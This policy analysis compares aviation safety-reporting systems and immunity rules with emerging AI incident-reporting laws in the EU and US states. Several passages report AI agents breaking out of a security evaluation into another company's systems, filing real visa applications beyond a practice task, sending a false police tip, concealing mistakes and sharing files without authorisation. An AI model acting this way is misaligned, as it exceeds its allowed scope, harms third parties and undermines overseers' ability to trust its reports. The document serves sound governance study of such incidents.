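NASA's briefing lists three replies to its alerts from 2023 as successes. One concerned the Los Angeles markings. In another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the circuit that aircraft fly while they wait, and promised to correct them. In the third, the airport at Charlotte already knew about the confusion that a pilot had reported and blamed it on a ramp controller's incorrect instructions. NASA chose these cases, so they show that alerts can work but not how often they do. In the 1990s the FAA and NASA evaluated the programme themselves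 and concluded that the alert process needed improvement. Corrie wrote in *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) that the rules on confidentiality and immunity limited what the two agencies could change.

On 22 March 2026 an Air Canada aircraft hit a fire truck on a runway at New York's LaGuardia Airport, killing both pilots. A controller had cleared the truck to cross. In *‘Please do something’*, Ellis and Hicken (2026) found at least a dozen ASRS reports about hazards at LaGuardia from the previous two years. In July 2024 a copilot reported that controllers had cleared his aircraft to cross a runway while another was landing, and stopped it just in time. In the summer of 2025 a pilot wrote that on stormy days LaGuardia was starting to feel like Washington's airport before the collision there.

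Ellis and Hicken did not establish whether NASA had sent an alert about any of these reports, and they noted that the newest reports can take several months to appear in the database. The LaGuardia reports reached the public in the pilots' own words, and any official responsible for the airport could have read them, though the usual caution about hindsight applies.

### Staff and money

The FAA pays for ASRS through an agreement with NASA, but NASA pays the director's salary itself to protect the system's independence (NASA, 2017). A contractor does most of the work. In 2018 the contractor was the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which had 28 people working on ASRS, some part-time. Connell said that year that funding had been flat since 1997, when the system received about 32,000 reports a year.

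According to NASA's 2025 filing, the contract costs about $3 million a year, almost all of it for labour. That is about $24 for each of the year's 126,000 reports. Even if all 28 people worked full time on nothing but reports, they would have about 27 minutes for each one, less than the reporter takes to write it. This explains why most reports get only a first reading. A scheme for frontier AI could read every report closely, because a handful of developers would send far fewer.

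The system is vulnerable because the regulator controls its budget, however well its data is protected. When NASA asked for public comments in 2025 as part of the filing, some pilots feared cuts. Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, quoted an AOPA official who had heard that it was only a routine review. NASA received 640 comments, which were overwhelmingly supportive. Several commenters wanted a mobile-friendly form, and one suggested using language models to summarise reports. Another warned that automated processing would harm safety if it could not guarantee anonymity.

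### How ASRS differs from the European repository

Most reports reach the European repository through an organisation, whereas ASRS takes them from individuals, who can write without telling their employer. Airlines also forward reports to ASRS, which has narrowed this difference. A mechanic who distrusts his company can still write to NASA directly, and a European mechanic can similarly use his state's voluntary system.

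European regulators can see which airline was involved, but journalists cannot see the reports at all. In the US, anyone can read the narratives that NASA publishes, and users have run more than 420,000 searches since 2006, but even the FAA cannot see the airline's name. A regulator who wants to compare operators therefore needs the European system, while the American one is more useful to a pilot, researcher or small manufacturer who wants to know how a certain mistake happens.

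ASRS also has no equivalent of the follow-up analysis that European organisations must give their authorities. Its record normally ends with the reporter's account and the analyst's coding. NASA cannot ask the reporter for more information, because it no longer knows who wrote the report.

NASA cannot order a repair. If the Ohio airport received an alert about the hidden stop sign and did nothing, NASA could raise this in its monthly call with the FAA, and the FAA would have to decide whether to act. In the Portuguese case, the authority that received the airport's report would itself have to make sure somebody cut the bush.

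## What frontier AI developers must report today, and who pools it

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California law already required developers to report certain AI incidents, but state officials said the breach did not meet the law's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

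Four laws impose reporting duties on frontier AI developers: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. By early December 2026, only the European and Californian duties had taken effect.

### Who has to report

The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The three American states set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A model trained with an amount of computation between the two thresholds can therefore create reporting duties in the EU but none in the United States. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that the Illinois law covers only a handful of companies today.

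The states also single out large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties such as publishing a safety framework. In California and New York, though, every frontier developer has to report incidents. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, lets the attorney general seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first unreported incident and $3 million for later ones.

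The AI laws put the duty to report on the company, whereas European aviation law puts it on individuals first. An engineer who notices that a model has misbehaved does not have to tell any authority, and her employer decides whether the event must be reported. Members of the public can also file reports in California and New York, but officials are only required to review developers' reports.

A firm that builds a product on someone else's model has no reporting duty under the state laws unless it is a frontier developer itself. In the EU it may have one under Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines for that article leave out the separate duty on model providers.

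*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York should base the duty to report on an AI agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, rather than on computing power, and should extend reporting along the whole supply chain. An agent running on a small model can do damage if it has enough autonomy and the right tools. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers who release models for anyone to download also can't see what goes wrong on other people's machines.

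That would bring AI closer to aviation, where fuel companies and maintenance firms report as well as airlines. It would also be far harder to run, because hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were already in circulation by early 2026 and no authority licenses the people who make them. An aviation authority, by contrast, starts with a list of the airlines, airports and repair shops it has certified.

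### What triggers a report

California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
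4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. In New York, a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

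The Hugging Face breach does not easily fit any of the four parts. There is no sign that it hurt anyone or caused damage approaching a billion dollars. That leaves the fourth part, which would require the agents to have deceived OpenAI itself and to have demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk in doing so. A lawyer could try to argue that they did, but the Californian officials read the text in its natural sense.

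Three of the four parts apply only after harm has occurred. The fourth covers one rare kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer. A developer could lose control of a model for a week and not have to report it to California, as long as nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the company. An aviation law with the same scope would require airlines to report crashes but not two jets passing within 500 feet of each other.

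GovAI recommends extending the mandatory regimes to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warned that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce information of little use. He preferred to concentrate on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. European aviation authorities are short of time to analyse reports, which gives his argument some support, but it is weaker when only a handful of companies would be reporting.

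The AI Act calls a reportable event a "serious incident". Unlike a serious incident in aviation, it requires harm that has already occurred. The malfunction or incident must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

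The Act requires model providers only to report "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and companies that don't sign may show compliance in other ways. One of the Code's deadlines applies to serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, which is probably the closest match to what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI, which signed, may also have notified the EU as a precaution.

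An incident at Anthropic falls further outside the mandatory rules. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Nobody was hurt and nothing broke, so no state law would have required a report, and the incident hardly fits the EU's definition either. Anthropic told the government voluntarily.

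### How fast, and counting from when

The deadlines range from two days to fifteen.

| Law | Who reports | First report due | Recipient | Reporting duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation (Regulation 376/2014) | Listed staff, then their organisation | 72 hours, then another 72 | National authority, which passes it to the ECR | November 2015 |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | August 2025 |
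| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Probably January 2028 |

In the EU, signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of harm. Companies have had this duty since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Hugging Face breach happened a few weeks before the Commission could enforce the duty.

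All three states give developers only 24 hours to disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, but not necessarily the office that collects the reports.

Incident reporting in Illinois is more likely to start in 2028 than in 2027, but accounts of the law conflict. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* gives an effective date of 1 January 2027, with audits a year later, while CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that legislators moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The National Law Review reconciles the two by dating each duty separately, with only the yearly disclosure statements and the ban on false statements starting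 in 2027 and incident reporting starting in 2028.

If a developer establishes on 7 June 2027 that it has lost control of a model and that someone has died as a result, it must report to New York's office by 10 June, the EU's AI Office by 17 June and California's Office of Emergency Services by 22 June.

California's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which could tempt a company to keep investigating before classifying an event as one. New York closes this gap by starting its 72-hour deadline either on discovery or when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred.

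Neither rule helps if nobody notices the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the tip went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A pilot knows at once when a van interrupts a landing, but an AI agent can finish its task without any human watching. For AI, the weeks before discovery can therefore matter more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

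Signatories of the Code of Practice undertake to search news reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents under the AI Act, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report such incidents to them, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

After the first report, the Code also requires a signatory to send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports have to cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. European airlines follow a similar sequence, but their final analysis is due within three months of the original notification, whereas the Code's 60 days begin only when the incident is resolved. A company that never fully resolves an incident could therefore keep sending four-weekly updates without having to file a final report.

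The American states require much less. California's form must record the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. New York copied these four items. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report in either state, but neither law requires it to. Unlike European aviation law, neither requires a follow-up analysis.

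### Where the reports go

None of the bodies that receive AI developers' reports quite matches NASA, which has technical knowledge and no power to punish. California sends the reports to its emergency management agency, and New York sends them to a new office inside its financial regulator, which may pass them to the attorney general. In Illinois, the attorney general receives them directly and is the only official who can seek penalties. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

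New York's office will have a steadier source of money than NASA's ASRS, because large developers must pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares, while ASRS depends on the FAA's budget. The office will also receive information when no incident has occurred, because large developers must send it a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

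Each of these bodies will have a separate collection. The laws allow the state offices to forward reports to other agencies and the federal government, but do not require it. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general. California officials must strongly consider trade secrets and national security before forwarding any. If a developer reports one incident to California, New York and the EU, no common database like the ECR receives all three reports. The offices also don't share a coding scheme that would let someone match the entries.

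Splitting reports among several offices does less damage than it would in aviation because few companies are involved. Nearly every large developer operates in all these places, so each office should receive reports of mostly the same events, and the most complete collection would come close to a full pool. But the reporting triggers differ, so the EU would hold cases that California never receives, as it did after the Hugging Face breach.

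Both California and New York may let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document with an equivalent or stricter reporting standard. New York requires developers who do this to send it copies of their federal reports when they file them. California's text, as reproduced by CounselStack, has no such requirement, so if a federal process ever qualified, a developer could satisfy California's law without sending the state a report.

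Other developers have even less access than the public bodies do. California and New York have exempted incident reports from their public records laws and, unlike the ECR, have no procedure for other companies to request them. According to CalMatters (2025), even the reports that reach California's legislators and governor may be redacted to protect trade secrets. Everyone else will have to rely on the yearly reports of anonymised, aggregated information that each state's office must write, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. The offices must send these reports to the governor and legislators and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

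GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share what they learned from an incident with the rest of the industry, or to let outsiders investigate it. If one company discovers that a common way of isolating test environments fails, its competitors may keep using it.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that the United States had no central database of AI incidents. She proposed one that would combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, as European aviation does. Developers would have to report events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons materials, and could voluntarily report near misses and operational failures. State laws since then have established parts of the mandatory system, and voluntary reporting is taking shape in Washington and inside the companies.

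### Reports that no law requires

On 16 October 2026, three US federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

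It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether to define the task or to preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking and include agents moving machinery without permission or making unauthorised payments.

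This definition is the closest in AI policy to the EU's idea of an occurrence, because it covers events that endangered safety, even if they caused no harm. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both look like control incidents under it, although California's definition leaves them out.

If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies count the action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The TechRadar article, by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. His firm has a commercial interest in the subject, and the agencies have a sensible reason to distinguish a model that departs from its task from one hijacked by an outsider. Still, a shared pool should include both kinds of incident, because the same trick may work on every company's agents.

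Voluntary practices issued by NIST, the NSA and CISA ask companies to meet their existing legal duties, including any duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also ask companies to share information on control incidents and near misses voluntarily with the AI centres at NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public what happened, where appropriate, as early as feasible. NIST resembles NASA in that it does technical work and does not regulate AI companies. The NSA is an intelligence agency, which may make some developers, especially foreign ones, less willing to report freely.

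A second federal channel may be less voluntary. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the day before the three agencies published their practices, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer, writing in early November, described the government as still building this system, and he cited no statute as the basis for the requirement. If Michael's process and the agencies' channels both go ahead, a developer could end up reporting the same control incident to three parts of the federal government as well as to the states.

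NIST is also revising its general guidance on incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for a possible new part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, a study of what information companies need to share, and a standing community where they could exchange lessons. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind these plans. Even without a database, such a community could do some of what CALLBACK, NASA's monthly bulletin, does.

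OpenAI has begun publishing reports on its own models' misalignment, which it defines as behaviour inconsistent with their intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. In September 2026 it released six reports covering the previous six months. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reported that in these cases models had written their own instructions into task summaries, concealed mistakes, uploaded files to the internet so they could cite them, and shared files with other agents without authorisation.

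Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and sort the case into one of three tracks. They aim to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties, have no deadline, so serious incidents are the most likely to take longest to reach the public.

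Like the narratives NASA publishes, these reports let outsiders read about errors that harmed nobody. However, NASA's analysts choose among reports from thousands of organisations and have no stake in any of them, whereas OpenAI decides which of its own failures to publish. OpenAI has also warned that the six cases do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs, and NASA's database has the same limitation.

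The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026, would pool findings across companies. Its backers cite ASRS as their model. To copy ASRS faithfully, SAFE would need a recipient as neutral as NASA and analysts who understand the AI models well enough to recognise when two companies have described the same fault.

### What anyone has counted

No authority appears to have published the number of AI incident reports it has received. California's Office of Emergency Services had no reason to do so yet. The state's register of required reports, in its entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the office's first report and lists none as filed.

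The available counts come from companies' public disclosures. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by AI agents during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half reached someone outside the company. The article's own tally, which adds other documented cases, exceeds 80. It does not give its criteria, so the gap may reflect either undisclosed incidents or a looser definition. GovAI found that the public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. California's first yearly report will cover only critical safety incidents, so it could include very few or none of these cases if state officials apply the threshold as they did to the Hugging Face breach.

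## Protecting the people and companies that report

Under the AI laws, a developer's main reason to report an incident is the penalty for not reporting it. Aviation law has penalties too, but US and EU authorities also promise, within limits, not to use a person's admission of a mistake against them.

### What a reporter gets in return

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes reporting his own mistake. While flying himself around California, he briefly clipped the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. The controller had told him to remain clear of it, but another radio call blocked part of the message, and he thought he had been cleared to enter. Nobody was hurt. He says he reported the event to NASA because it could not penalise him, had no commercial stake in the matter and protected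 his identity, and because filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an unintentional violation.

According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, pilots often file to obtain immunity from penalties, and the FAA itself calls that immunity an incentive. Immunity can't be the whole explanation, because many reporters have broken no rule, and the FAA's own 1975 scheme offered a waiver but didn't win pilots' trust. Reporters seem to want both a promise of protection and a recipient they trust to keep it.

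NASA expects that it would lose a significant amount of safety data if the protections were removed. Nobody has tested this, and NASA has an interest in the programme. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, offers limited support with a comparison based on interviews with fifteen laboratory workers and five aviation workers. The laboratory workers, whose field has no legal rule against punishing honest mistakes, were extremely reluctant to report. The two fields differ in many other ways, so the missing rule may be only one cause.

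### The American bargain

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using reports sent to NASA under the FAA's Aviation Safety Reporting Program, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action. The only exceptions are for information about accidents and criminal offences.

That regulation alone would not have helped Accascina much, because controllers can see aircraft on radar. If the FAA learns of a violation from radar or from a controller, it can act on that evidence. A separate waiver covers this situation. It comes from an advisory circular, AC 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes neither a fine nor a suspension of the licence if four conditions hold:

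1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It involved no crime or accident, and it did not reveal that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the licence.
3. In the five years before the event, no FAA enforcement action found that the person had broken an aviation law or regulation.
4. The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

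Accascina misheard an instruction, so his violation was inadvertent, and no accident followed. With a clean record and a report filed within ten days, he would have kept his licence even if the FAA had tracked him through the airspace. He would have had to produce the date-stamped strip himself, because NASA keeps no copy. According to the AviationPros trade-press article *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, the FAA has no access to an ASRS report unless the pilot introduces it in a hearing or similar proceeding.

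Pilots can report to NASA as often as they like, but they can generally use the penalty waiver only once in five years. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, that finding counts against the pilot next time, even if the FAA imposed no penalty. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

The meaning of "inadvertent" is open to dispute. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, agreed with a judge that a pilot's conduct had been neither deliberate nor inadvertent. A pilot can therefore lose the waiver without meaning to break a rule. The waiver also has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports. The circular carries a notice that its contents lack the force of law, so the FAA could presumably narrow the waiver without changing any regulation.

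Neither promise covers accidents or crimes, and the FAA receives those reports with names attached. A pilot who reports a mistake that badly injured a passenger gets no protection from ASRS, although the same mistake might have qualified if no one had been badly hurt.

Journalists and lawyers cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get the names of people who report to NASA. The agency withholds them under the Act's exemptions for internal deliberations and personal privacy. Once analysts have de-identified a report, they can retrieve it only by a number that does not lead back to the person who filed it.

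### The European just culture rule

The sole stated objective of the European Union's 2014 regulation is to prevent accidents and incidents without attributing blame or liability. Article 15(2) therefore forbids authorities and organisations to use reported information to assign blame, or for any purpose other than safety. Under the underlying principle of just culture, front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable.

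In the Portuguese runway example, the van driver passed a stop sign that a bush had hidden. The captain's report mentions him, and Article 16 protects people mentioned in a report as well as those who write one. The Portuguese state may not start proceedings over an unintentional infringement that it knows about only from a report (Article 16(6)). If disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin on other evidence, nobody may use the report against him (Article 16(7)). The airport may not punish him based on what the captain wrote (Article 16(9)). The authority can still require him to retrain, because Article 16(5) lets it take any action that safety requires.

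Under Article 16(10), the driver loses this protection if he acted with wilful misconduct, for example by seeing the sign and driving past it to save time. He also loses it if he showed a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and so caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. A driver who misread the airport map would probably stay protected, while one who ignored two radio warnings probably would not. A recital adds that people also lose protection if they had their own duty to report the event and intentionally failed to do so. These exceptions should rarely apply if SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto*, a text from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, is right that only a very small proportion of human actions is criminally relevant.

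European law leaves two large gaps in this protection. Article 16(6) does not override national criminal law, so a prosecutor whose country's criminal code requires action can still act. A recital also leaves it to national law whether third parties can sue. If the van had hit the jet, an injured passenger could have sued the airport, and national law would have determined whether the court could see the reports. States may extend the ban on using reports to cover civil and criminal cases, but they don't have to. Article 15(4) therefore calls for aviation authorities to make advance arrangements with courts and prosecutors that balance the needs of justice against the continued supply of safety information.

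European protection covers accidents and does not require the reporter to have a clean record. It is weaker than the American waiver in one respect, because it does not apply if the authority also learns of the violation from another source. If the Portuguese authority had found the van on the airport's own cameras, Article 16(6) would not have stopped it from penalising the driver.

### How well the European rules worked

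In its 2021 evaluation, the European Commission found that only seven member states had any arrangement with their judicial authorities. The Commission said this was because member states lacked guidance on what an arrangement should contain, lacked resources, and were not obliged to make one. The last reason is odd, since Article 15(4) reads like an obligation.

Article 16(12) also requires each state to name a body that enforces the just culture rules and hears complaints from staff. Only a limited number of states had, and the Commission opened infringement proceedings against others. Few people knew about the bodies that did exist. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants were aware of one in their country.

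Companies also have to adopt internal just culture rules after consulting staff representatives. The Commission found signs that companies were adopting the rules on paper but could not establish whether they followed them. Some people at a workshop in November 2019 described a few instances of treatment that seemed to contradict the rules. In air traffic control, employers and unions went further and jointly wrote guiding principles for managers and staff.

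De-identification protects people in small organisations least. If a repair shop employs four mechanics and one of them reports a wrongly fitted part, the other three can probably guess who wrote the report. Article 6(2) lets small organisations share the handling of reports, so someone outside the shop could read the report first, but the event would be just as recognisable.

The United Kingdom kept the regulation in amended form after leaving the EU and made its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), responsible for the just culture rules. The CAA warns on its *Just Culture* page that gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts may still bring regulatory action, and it offers an independent review panel to people who want to challenge a decision. British staff therefore know where to complain, but the CAA also penalises pilots, so a pilot with a complaint about the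 CAA has to take it there first.

### When the reporter is an AI company

These aviation protections were written mainly for individuals. The EU regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, and the American waiver protects a person's licence. Article 16(6) is not expressly limited to individuals, but the recital that explains it refers to individuals' fear of incriminating themselves. Under the AI laws, the company reports. It faces regulators, possible lawsuits and investors who may sell their shares. A regulator can make promises only about its own conduct, not about what litigants or investors will do.

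The idea of an honest mistake is also harder to apply to AI incidents. No employee at Anthropic decided to file 20 incomplete visa applications, and just culture's test of whether an action matched a person's experience and training doesn't work for a model. The test can still apply to the people who decided that a test agent could reach the open web and how closely to monitor it. An engineer who followed normal practice made an honest mistake. Managers who leave the same route open after several published escapes come closer to disregarding an obvious risk, so each incident that becomes public should reduce the protection for the next one.

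The American conditions would need changes too. Almost every developer running agents at scale would fail a test that required five years without a violation, so a safe harbour should depend on whether the company had already been warned about the same failure. The ten-day limit is useful, however, in that it runs from when the person became aware or *should have become aware*. A company that took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the police would have to explain why it had not checked sooner.

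Aviation has a separate arrangement for companies, which is a closer model for AI incident reporting than ASRS. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) lets airlines and other certified organisations disclose their own apparent violations, and its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) does the same for organisations that design and build aircraft. The company reports to the regulator under its own name. Broadly, it has to disclose the violation before the FAA learns of it from another source, stop the practice immediately and adopt a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. The FAA then closes the case without a fine.

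AviationPros warns that the FAA need not accept the deal. If officials doubt that a company is fit to operate, they can decide that the programme does not apply and shut the company down. A similar exception would be worth keeping for a regulator of frontier AI. A developer whose agent broke out of an evaluation could avoid a penalty for the breach by reporting it early, suspending that type of evaluation and agreeing a repair, but a developer that had lost control of its systems altogether would get no such promise.

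### Separating reports from liability

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. They concluded that systems can in theory pursue both learning and accountability but rarely do, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer reports to a regulator that may fine them for what they write. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need one system for learning and another that can trigger audits. Aviation already has separate systems, and the FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff.

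Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports a similar argument by Chatzipanagiotis, who wants to improve the EU AI Act's reporting rules by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. Ansari adds that when the same body plays several roles, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. The Act currently leans towards accountability. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists accountability for providers as one purpose of incident reports, alongside early warning, corrective measures and public trust, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields (*EU AI Act unpacked 30*, 2025). The aviation regulation rules out blame as a purpose.

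*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the aviation regulation as evidence that reporting can be mandatory without reporters being punished, and suggests similar treatment for Article 73. European experience supports this more as a claim about law than about practice, because few states had built the institutions the regulation requires.

The objection to protecting those who report is that it could hide corporate fault. A pilot who reports a near miss was in danger along with the passengers. An AI company's managers usually bear little of the harm their model does to strangers, so they have less reason to be candid once the threat of punishment has gone. Aviation also shows that a good culture in an industry does not guarantee one in every company. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) endorses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's maxim that blame is the enemy of safety, but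 describes Boeing's internal culture as one that fostered irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that if developers keep incident data to themselves, outsiders cannot analyse it or hold the developers to account.

A reader who commented on Accascina's article raised what may be the harder problem. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, but an AI oversight body that relies on volunteered evidence has no comparable way to detect incidents. Immunity encourages reporting only if staying silent is risky. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone else will discover an incident. New York's maximum penalty for a first unreported incident is $1 million, so the expected penalty for silence is at most $100,000. That is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million, so a promise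 to waive it would give little reason to report. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so the expected penalty there could be much larger. In either place, a safe harbour would work better if outsiders were more likely to find incidents.

Aviation's protections are narrower than critics fear, because they cover the report but leave the underlying facts available to others. The US regulation stops the FAA from using the report, but the FAA can still use radar, recordings and witnesses. The NTSB can investigate an accident regardless of what anyone told NASA, and EU law leaves victims' lawsuits to national courts.

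For AI, those facts are mostly in logs that the developer holds. A safe harbour without a duty to keep the logs would therefore protect developers far more than aviation's rules protect those who report. GovAI's brief recommends piloting safe harbours for early and candid reports, together with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers carry out their plans to fix failures. With all of these in place, the case for a safe harbour against regulatory fines seems stronger than the case against it. The case for shielding developers from claims by people their models have harmed is much weaker, and European aviation law offers no such protection.

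California currently offers neither a waiver nor strong protection for the report. Reports are exempt from public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services can still forward them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties, and a court can still order a developer to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to write as little as the form allows.

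### Employees who speak up

The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed a confidential database where AI professionals could raise ethical concerns. Employees instead have whistleblower laws, which are meant for reporting that an employer is doing something dangerous or illegal. An ASRS reporter usually describes an event that nobody intended, and often her own part in it.

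SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Airlines that report to European authorities get less feedback than this.

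The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who report breaches inside the company or to an authority, and in some circumstances those who go public.

Neither law helps an engineer who accidentally gave a test agent a working password and wants other companies to know how it happened. She is reporting her own mistake, not a catastrophic risk or an illegal act. She fears that her manager will blame her or that she will breach a confidentiality agreement. The FAA's waiver would not help her, because she has no licence to lose. Article 16(9) of the aviation regulation, which forbids employers to punish staff on the basis of a report, would address the first fear. A legislature could copy that rule for AI, however few developers there are, and add a clause overriding confidentiality agreements for reports to an approved recipient.

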